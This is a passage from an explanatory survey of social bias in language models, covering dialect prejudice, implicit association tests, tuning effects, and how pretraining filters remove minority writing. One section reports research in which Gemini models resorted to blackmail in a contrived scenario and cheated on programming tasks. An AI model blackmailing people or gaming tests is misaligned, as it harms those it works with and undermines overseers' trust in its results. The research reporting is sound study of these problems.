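Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The adjectives the models associated most with African American English were more negative than those people had chosen for African Americans in any of the studies, including the one from 1933. When a prompt named African Americans, however, four of the five models, including GPT-4, produced adjectives more positive than people had chosen in any year. After also testing other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors, the researchers concluded that a general bias against nonstandard English couldn't explain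 the result.

The dialect also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The trials were unrealistic, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision.

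Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of tuning by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. They used ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2.

| Average favourability of the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When the prompt only contains the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

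Overt bias fell substantially, while the change in covert bias was too small to distinguish from chance, so the gap between them widened. We would expect this pattern if tuning hid bias, and it is the best-known evidence that it does. But GPT-3.5 was a later model that differed from GPT-3 in more than feedback training, so other changes in training may have contributed. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but their comparison doesn't support that, since the difference in strength was not significant either.

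The covert side didn't, they suggest, because the usual collections of human ratings contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The formula for ideal RLHF implies that this omission matters a great deal. Suppose a base model considers "cook" three times as likely as "professor" for a speaker of African American English, and the two equally likely for a speaker of standard English. If the reward takes no account of dialect, tuning changes the odds by the same factor for both speakers. Doubling the odds of "professor" makes the odds of "cook" against "professor" three to two for the first speaker and one to two for the second. The odds of "cook" are still three times as high for the first speaker, and would be after any amount of such tuning.

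Tuning may also add a new bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to text resembling African American English. Training on such scores would steer a model away from writing in the dialect.

### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

A second line of research adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Many people who express egalitarian views still pair negative words with marginalised groups faster than with other groups. Psychologists have long disputed whether the test reveals hidden attitudes or only associations absorbed from people's surroundings. The second interpretation suits language models better, since they absorb such associations during pretraining.

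Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on existing bias tests. (This study was led by the psychologist Xuechunzi Bai, not the Bai who led *Constitutional AI*.) For example, when a question about a stereotype didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a list of words and told it to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each.

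The preprint of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), sets out the score. If $a$ and $b$ are the two labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the words that a stereotype connects with each, and $N(a, X_a)$ is the number of words from $X_a$ that the model labelled $a$, then

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

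The score is 1 for a perfectly stereotyped answer and 0 for an even one. In one answer, where the labels were "girl" and "boy", GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

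All eight models that Bai, Wang and colleagues tested were tuned, and on average they showed a bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, nearly always in the expected direction. Sexual orientation was an exception, with a bias in favour of gay people. The models never refused the word task. The researchers also gave them small decisions to make. GPT-4 had disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people, but when it had to divide workshops on weddings and management between a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive position. These biases were weaker than those in the word task.

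The study shows that a model can pass the usual tests and still make stereotyped choices. It can't show whether tuning hid a bias, because it includes no base models. The racial bias was greatest when the label was the word "black", smaller for African or Arab names, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. English speakers also use "black" to describe moods and market crashes, so part of the score may reflect associations with the colour rather than with race. The hiring decisions are harder to explain this way because they concern people.

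### The same model before and after tuning

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with each of the previous two studies, supplied the missing comparison between a base model and a tuned one. Meta published both versions of Llama 3 with the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from tuning. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and negative qualities in general. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to match the words itself.

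In the version with 70 billion parameters, agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% before tuning to 8.1% after it, but tuning apparently made the covert bias worse. On the implicit prompts, the model matched "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time before tuning and 91.4% after it, while a model without bias would do so half the time.

However, when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with first names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned the other way. When they specified that the words meant colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as with the bare words. The tuned model was treating "black" as a colour. Sun and colleagues found signs of this in a smaller version of Llama 3, whose internal activity for "black" resembled race and colour about equally before tuning and resembled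 colour more afterwards. They think the tuned model has learned to avoid stereotypes when it detects that the subject is race, but fails to detect this in ambiguous prompts.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, such as matching the colour black with "guilty". That is a reasonable standard for a product, since a reader may well take offence, but such an association isn't evidence that the model would treat a Black person worse. The result with names suggests that the tuned model might not, at least on this task. The usual summary of the paper, "Tuning increases implicit bias", is therefore too strong. The experiment doesn't fit the idea that tuning hides a bias very well either. A hidden bias should have stayed about the same, but tuning made the answers to ambiguous prompts worse while improving the overt answers.

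More tuning then fixed much of the problem. Sun and colleagues trained the smaller tuned model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to race. Its implicit bias fell from 97.3% to about 42%, and its explicit bias also fell. Training only the early layers worked best overall, because training the late layers or all layers left the model failing to answer about 17% of the time. The smaller model had started with 61.1% explicit bias despite Meta's tuning, so that tuning hadn't hidden much.

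In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general prejudice. They had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among the models that could continue from those two words alone, the odds of a negative sentence were about twice as high after "They are" as after "We are". Models tuned to follow instructions showed less hostility towards "them" than their base models did, but about as much favouritism towards "us".

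This is a good sign for tuning, because the prompt names no group, so the model has no obvious cue to be careful. Models tuned on people's preferences improved on both measures, but their improvement is less certain because they needed a longer prompt than their base models. Among models that could handle both prompts, changing the prompt raised the bias in one and lowered it in others. Matched comparisons often have this problem, since a base model may not follow a questionnaire at all. The Llama base model's 49.6% agreement could partly reflect random answers.

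### Do newer models do better?

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the widest recent test. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 short texts in both African American and standard English. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text or its writer.

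| Question | Change in "yes" answers for African American English, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 |
| Would you hire this person? | −31 |
| Is this person intelligent? | −18 |
| Is the writer angry? | +15 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 |

The figure for professional tone is the least troubling, because a model could give that answer just from knowing what offices expect. Such knowledge wouldn't explain the figure for intelligence. All 19 models were also less willing to hire the speakers of African American English. The texts may exaggerate the gap somewhat, since Törnberg created the dialect versions by systematically applying a list of features, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that stereotypes grow stronger as such features become more frequent. Still, the basic 2024 finding holds for much newer models.

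Results with names were very different. Every model was slightly more willing to hire people with Black or Arab names than people with white names and the same biography, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. GPT-4's preference for white executives in the earlier study suggested the opposite, although choosing between two candidates is a different task from answering yes or no about one. The models still tended to describe people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected the bias that auditors check most often. Swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" on a CV is a much better-known experiment than rewriting the CV in another dialect. The explanation is plausible, but the study includes no base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the reversal.

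*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets with three tuned models, which rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was greater when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants, than when it rated them separately, though further tests on other Llama models didn't show this consistently. Telling the model which dialect it was reading increased the bias further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the finding of Hofmann and colleagues, whose models were more positive when the prompt explicitly named African Americans. However, Kondapally and colleagues' prompts named a dialect instead. Developers may have trained their models to be careful when a prompt mentions African Americans but not when it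 names their dialect.

The researchers then targeted the dialect gap directly by training a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. This reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons. They tested the same model before and after tuning, so the change is real, though partial. Training with pairs like these rewards the model for treating the two dialects equally, which ordinary human ratings don't do.

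In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-association task on newer models, using fifteen stereotypes that had produced a consistent bias in the original study. Each model answered directly or after writing out its reasoning.

| Models | Average bias, direct answer | Average bias, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
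| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the clearest case of a bias that is hidden but still present. Both columns use the same parameters, so reasoning kept the association out of the answer without removing it from the model. (The OpenAI row compares two different models.) Reasoning had no such effect on harmless associations, such as the negative connotation of the word "cause", so the models that improved were apparently correcting for stereotypes in particular. For the people it would affect, a bias that never reaches the answer may be no worse than no bias, but it returns when someone turns reasoning off to save time or money.

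Newer models show less bias when a name reveals someone's group in a hiring question, and some improve when they reason first. They show little sign of progress on dialect. The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025, and the studies use different scales, so their results don't establish a reliable trend. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites research in which larger models had less explicit but more implicit bias, a pattern that Hofmann and colleagues also found. If it holds, increasing model size won't by itself close the gap between the two.

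### Who writes the examples

Some of the best evidence that tuning can change more than the surface comes from research on traits other than prejudice. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that these models behaved much like the finished products. Their refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests were similar to those of the finished products, and they cheated on programming tasks about as often.

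The post's title credits fine-tuning for the behaviour, but the text credits the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning. One reader asked how much came from each. The comparison can't show this because it omits the untuned models' scores. Another reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might just be ineffective. The researchers warn against extending the finding to other companies' models, and their tests didn't cover social bias.

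A more informative follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, examines three unwanted traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes denied that the year was 2026, it resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario, and it expressed distress when users kept telling it it was wrong. Deleting examples of such behaviour from the fine-tuning data, the obvious remedy, often worked badly.

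To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the example answers. The blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely didn't when models from other developers had. Since the base model and the prompts were the same each time, pretraining hadn't fixed these two traits. Distress, however, depended little on which model wrote the answers and more on the choice of prompts, and there were signs that the base model mattered too.

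The researchers then looked at the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. The doubts about the date appeared when they used Gemini's answers for those prompts and other models' answers for the rest, and went away when they did the reverse. But when they deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to everything else, the doubts remained almost as common as before. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role play. The model seems to have picked up the trait from the remaining answers, perhaps from milder instances that nobody would think to remove, or because it had learned to imitate a whole character that has the trait. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, under 1% of the total, increased blackmail when other models wrote the rest.

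Deleting examples has worked in a simpler case. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on tweets by American partisans, which made it far more hostile to outgroups. Removing half of the hostile sentences from the tweets, or half of the self-congratulatory ones, made little difference. When they removed all of both kinds, the bias fell to about its level before fine-tuning, or below it. A classifier could recognise the unwanted sentences, and the test measured the same kind of sentence, whereas a habit such as blackmail has no such clear boundary.

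The Gemini experiments are encouraging for supporters of tuning because two undesirable traits disappeared without another pretraining run. Google DeepMind's later post, *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, reports that fine-tuning on example conversations also gave Gemini 3 Flash chosen traits that held up in unfamiliar situations. But the Gemini experiments count against cleaning tuning data by removing what looks wrong, the same objection Bender and her co-authors had made to filtering web text. Replacing the author of the examples is much closer to the deliberate selection they wanted, and to the PALMS approach of hiring a writer. A record of a tuning dataset should also state which model wrote the answers, since a reader could inspect every answer and still miss what a new model will learn from them.

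Nobody has shown that the same replacement would remove a prejudice. The new answers must come from a source that doesn't share the fault, which was easy to find for doubts about the date. Finding one for dialect prejudice would be harder, since all 19 models in Törnberg's study were less willing to hire people who wrote in African American English. The answers would probably have to come from people, or from a model first trained to treat dialects alike.

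## What filters remove besides the harm

Filters can misjudge dialect, as can chatbots that judge job applicants. If a filter treats African American English as abusive, it deletes harmless text and leaves even less of the dialect in the training data. Bender and colleagues warned of this in 2021, citing the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). Google researchers had made C4 from one month's crawl of the web, discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

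Most of the words on the list concern sex. One is "twink", which gay men use for a slim, young-looking man. Bender and colleagues expected the list to catch pornography and some hate speech, but also to remove much of what LGBTQ people write in their own online spaces. These spaces also contain reclaimed slurs, which are insults that a group has taken over and uses with pride or affection.

### How harmless text comes to look abusive

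A blocklist matches words regardless of context, so it treats pornography, medical advice and a court ruling on sex discrimination alike if all three contain the word "sex". A toxicity classifier uses the whole text, but it is trained on examples that people have labelled, so it also learns their mistakes.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. People who don't know African American English often mislabel it as toxic. Abuse also often targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in the abusive comments. Suppose 10% of the comments in a training set are abusive, but 60% of those containing "gay" are. A classifier can make fewer mistakes on that set by treating the word as a sign of abuse, but it will then also give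 a higher toxicity score to a harmless comment such as "My gay brother got married on Saturday".

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gathers several measurements of the problem. In a 2019 study, classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Another study used a popular toxicity service to score the tweets of well-known American drag queens, and many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

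A filter can wrongly remove much of a minority group's harmless writing and still have excellent overall scores. In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, a minority group wrote 5,000. Two percent of each group's documents are abusive, and the filter catches 90% of those. It rarely removes the majority's harmless documents, but it removes almost a third of the minority's.

| Invented example | Majority | Minority | Total |
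|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 995,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Abusive documents | 19,900 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Abusive documents removed | 17,910 | 90 | 18,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Share of all documents removed | 1.9% | 31.8% | 2.0% |

Engineers usually judge a filter by its precision, the share of removed documents that are abusive, and its recall, the share of abusive documents that it removes:

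$$\text{precision}=\frac{18{,}000}{18{,}000+2{,}000}=90\%\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{18{,}000}{20{,}000}=90\%$$

The filter classifies 99.6% of all documents correctly. But it removes 1,590 of the minority's documents, and only 90 of those are harmful, a precision of about 6%. The smaller the group, the less its losses affect the overall scores, so a developer has to test the filter on each group's text separately.

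### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. That version contained about 30 million more documents. They sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

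Of the identities the researchers checked, the list was most likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation. They read a small sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most were the kind of text the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

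The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues sorted documents by dialect using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. According to the classifier, the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. African American English made up 0.07% of the final corpus. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web text at all.

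The 42% may not be a good measure of how much ordinary speech C4 lost. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier on C4 and had three native speakers of the dialect check some of the results. At every level of classifier confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Before blocklisting, nearly 15% of the documents the classifier picked out shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics, which are more likely than conversation to contain a word on the blocklist.

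The blocklist removed many texts that the speakers considered offensive or stereotyped. But they thought 51% of the surviving texts with features of African American English were probably not by native speakers. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were company posts imitating the dialect, such as one with the phrase "Ball out by clicking the link below". A model trained on C4 is therefore trained on little African American English, and much of that is imitation.

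### Filtering, steering and screening compared

Developers could avoid a blocklist's crudest mistakes by using a classifier instead. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) by training 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, with and without further filtering. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, researchers had only trained GPT-2 further on clean text. The strictest filter in the DeepMind study removed every document that Perspective API scored above 0.05 for toxicity, which left 22% of C4.

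Welbl and colleagues compared filtering the training data with two methods applied after training. One was PPLM, the steering method from the earlier experiment. The other generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, it kept the least toxic of the four. The table shows the chance that Perspective API would rate at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

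| Treatment | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest filtering of training text | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Steering with PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Screening outputs | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Screening outputs did best of the three, even though the training-data filter had the advantage of using the same classifier that graded the results. Human raters agreed that all the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations with high toxicity scores to be harmless. Among the outputs of the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Further filtering to lower the score might have removed little besides that word.

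Strict filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss on C4 rose to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Loss increased more on text about some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, but filtering increased the loss on those sentences the most.

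Filtering also raised loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model was already worse at African American English, with a loss of 5.53 per token against 4.77. Because loss is logarithmic, this gap means the model typically gave the correct next token less than half as much probability in that dialect. Some of the further increase may come from training on only a fifth of the text, since a smaller corpus probably hurts performance most on rare kinds of writing. Training a model on a random 22% of C4 would help separate the effect of having less text from the effect of which text the filter removed.

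Screening, by contrast, raised the loss by a similar small amount for every group. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a screen lets through at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of any given text, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens can rise by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

If a screen blocks 99 out of every 100 texts about actresses, and each text has 100 tokens, the loss per token on those texts can rise by at most $-\ln(0.01)/100$, or about 0.046. That is tiny compared with the model's ordinary loss of 2.4, even though the product would almost never write about actresses. A small difference in loss between groups therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

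### Detoxifying a finished model

Xu and colleagues looked for the same damage in methods that don't change the pretraining text. They took GPT-2 and tried PPLM, screening, further training on harmless comments, and GeDi, which adjusts GPT-2's probabilities using those of a smaller model trained on the comments. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among.

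PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With GeDi, that ratio grew with the strength of the treatment and approached 400 at the strongest setting, which would be too extreme to be useful in a product.

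The researchers also gave the models the first halves of tweets in both dialects and had crowdworkers compare the results with plain GPT-2's. Every method made the output less toxic, but the treated models wrote worse continuations for African American English and were especially likely to change the subject. GeDi completed one tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Speakers of the dialect would have to switch to standard English to get a sensible answer. Products have had similar problems with identity terms. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for example, could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

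Most developers went on to use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its reward models often give African American English lower scores too. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for African American texts than for white mainstream ones.

Both approaches can suppress a group's language if their filtering, steering, screening or tuning relies on labels that wrongly mark it as abusive. The effects of a bad data filter last until the next pretraining run, but a company can replace a biased output screen without retraining the model, provided someone notices the bias.

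### How OpenAI corrected a skewed filter

A developer can also correct some of the imbalance before training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company did this for DALL·E 2, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It preferred to remove too much rather than too little, because it could teach a model new things later but would find it much harder to make the model forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed broke no rule.

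To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. When prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered version mostly drew men, and the filtered version drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased. A count of the captions supported this account, since filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

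OpenAI's solution was to give more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had thinned out. Its own illustration was a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one. Counting every remaining dog twice during training restores the balance. To do this without listing every possible category, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its answer to set the weight:

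$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered set, the image counts four times. With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. Further training with the weights also made the filtered model behave much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had found.

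The method only restores the proportions of the original data, in which chief executives were already mostly men. It also can't bring back what the filter removed entirely. In C4, weighting each surviving document in African American English about 1.6 times as heavily as one in white-aligned English would make up for the blocklist's uneven removal, but it would also give more weight to the company posts imitating the dialect.

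### Filters on recent web text

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of a 2024 web crawl. They looked for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed. Their "post-colonial" group also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table covers six of the filters, the last two of which keep documents that resemble a chosen source of good writing, as GPT-3's developers had done.

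| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
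| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The researchers conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically remove text about women more often than text about men. This holds for the blocklist and Profanity-check, but the differences for Perspective API are too small to matter. Among Western women, the filters removed text about pornographic actors most often, so part of the gap comes from text the filters were supposed to catch. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata.

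In 2021 nobody had measured what else GPT-3's quality filter removed, but researchers have since rebuilt such filters and tested them. The quality filters removed far more text than the harm filters did, and more of it was about men. They were also poor substitutes for a toxicity filter, since the Wikipedia version kept over 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. Many of the filters in effect selected by topic. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law, apparently because shops' pages contain more product lists than prose. The same rules varied little by region, removing 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Language filters could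 also discard English pages from countries where people mix English with another language.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 modern filters for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.18% in a lightly filtered corpus to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. However, most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations in the dialect than tweets or lyrics. Such transcripts are scarce online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that curators' choice of sources matters more than the filter.

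### Have better classifiers solved the problem?

Newer classifiers can make finer distinctions. The one in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts web pages into safe, toxic and "topical", a category for pages that discuss a harmful subject without being harmful. Pages that report on harm were still its most common false alarms on a deliberately difficult test. Older kinds of classifier also remain in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one popular model, toxic-bert, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average.

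The largest recent disagreement between filters and people appears in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters and of guardrails that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Both flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. People who reviewed the flagged content would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. People may tolerate text that a developer would prefer not to train on, but that does not easily explain such a large gap.

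Large language models can interpret context and follow a written policy, but in one test they also did poorly at distinguishing reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general models and four built for moderation on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with these judgments and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. On the n-word, only one system scored above zero, at 0.04.

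WildGuard, the moderation model with the worst result, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but it also flagged nearly every derogatory one. It was designed for requests to chatbots, while the test used social media posts. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some models and made others worse. Adding a sentence that permitted reclaimed language lowered the chance of a violation estimated by ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also let more real abuse through. The general models in the test, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

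Better classifiers can remove less harmless text than C4's blocklist did, but there is little sign that they have stopped making more mistakes about minorities than about other groups. Smaller losses can also result from a lenient threshold. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Perspective API deleted only sentences scoring at least 0.8 and removed very few mentions of anyone. With Welbl and colleagues' threshold of 0.05, it removed 78% of C4. To show progress, researchers would have to run old and new filters on the same text at the same recall and compare how much harmless writing each group loses.

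The filters behind the leading commercial models are harder to study because companies seldom publish them. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers initially responded to the 2021 paper, but then became less open about filtering and shifted their attention to post-training. In its report on Gemma, for example, Google discloses little more than that it used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

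The effect of filtering on the people who use a finished model is also largely unmeasured. All 19 models in Törnberg's study disfavored speakers of African American English in hiring, but counts of deleted documents and tests of how well a small model predicts tweets don't show whether filtering contributed. A developer could test this by training two models that differ only in whether the harmless dialect text is put back, then comparing their hiring choices.

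## Does a model need to see harmful text to behave well?

In 2021 Goldberg and Buckman argued for leaving abusive text in training corpora, which is harder to accept than restoring harmless dialect. They reasoned that a model never trained on offensive language can't recognise it, and that developers can't easily teach a model to avoid what it doesn't recognise. They offered no experiment to support this. Since 2023 several groups have pretrained models on different amounts of harmful text. Most of them have also tuned those models, which matters because few people use a base model directly.

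### Recognising abuse and producing it

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. To study toxicity, they scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. The most lenient threshold removed 2% of the text and the strictest removed 39%. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of the text that scored as least toxic.

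The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. The model trained with the inverse filter was the best at identifying toxicity on every test. These differences remained even though the researchers fine-tuned each model before each test on labelled examples of the abuse it had to identify.

Filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold. The smaller corpus, which Longpre and colleagues suggest may be the cause, can't fully explain the drop, because the inverse filter removed 8% of the text and raised scores by 1.7%, while a toxicity filter that removed only 5% lowered them by 0.7%. Part of the reason may be that toxic text is often well written. In the Pile, another corpus the researchers used, books were the most profane source and among the best in quality.

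This finding supports Goldberg's example of a website that needs a model to screen its comments. Longpre and colleagues measured toxic writing only in untuned models, so the finding doesn't show whether it is easier to stop a model from producing abuse if the model can recognise it.

### Is a model easier to tune after training on abuse?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, expected that it would be. Neural networks often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal activity. They have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

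$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for religion. A developer who pushes the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from religion. In a toy network, a concept's direction overlapped less with those of other concepts as its examples became more common in the training data.

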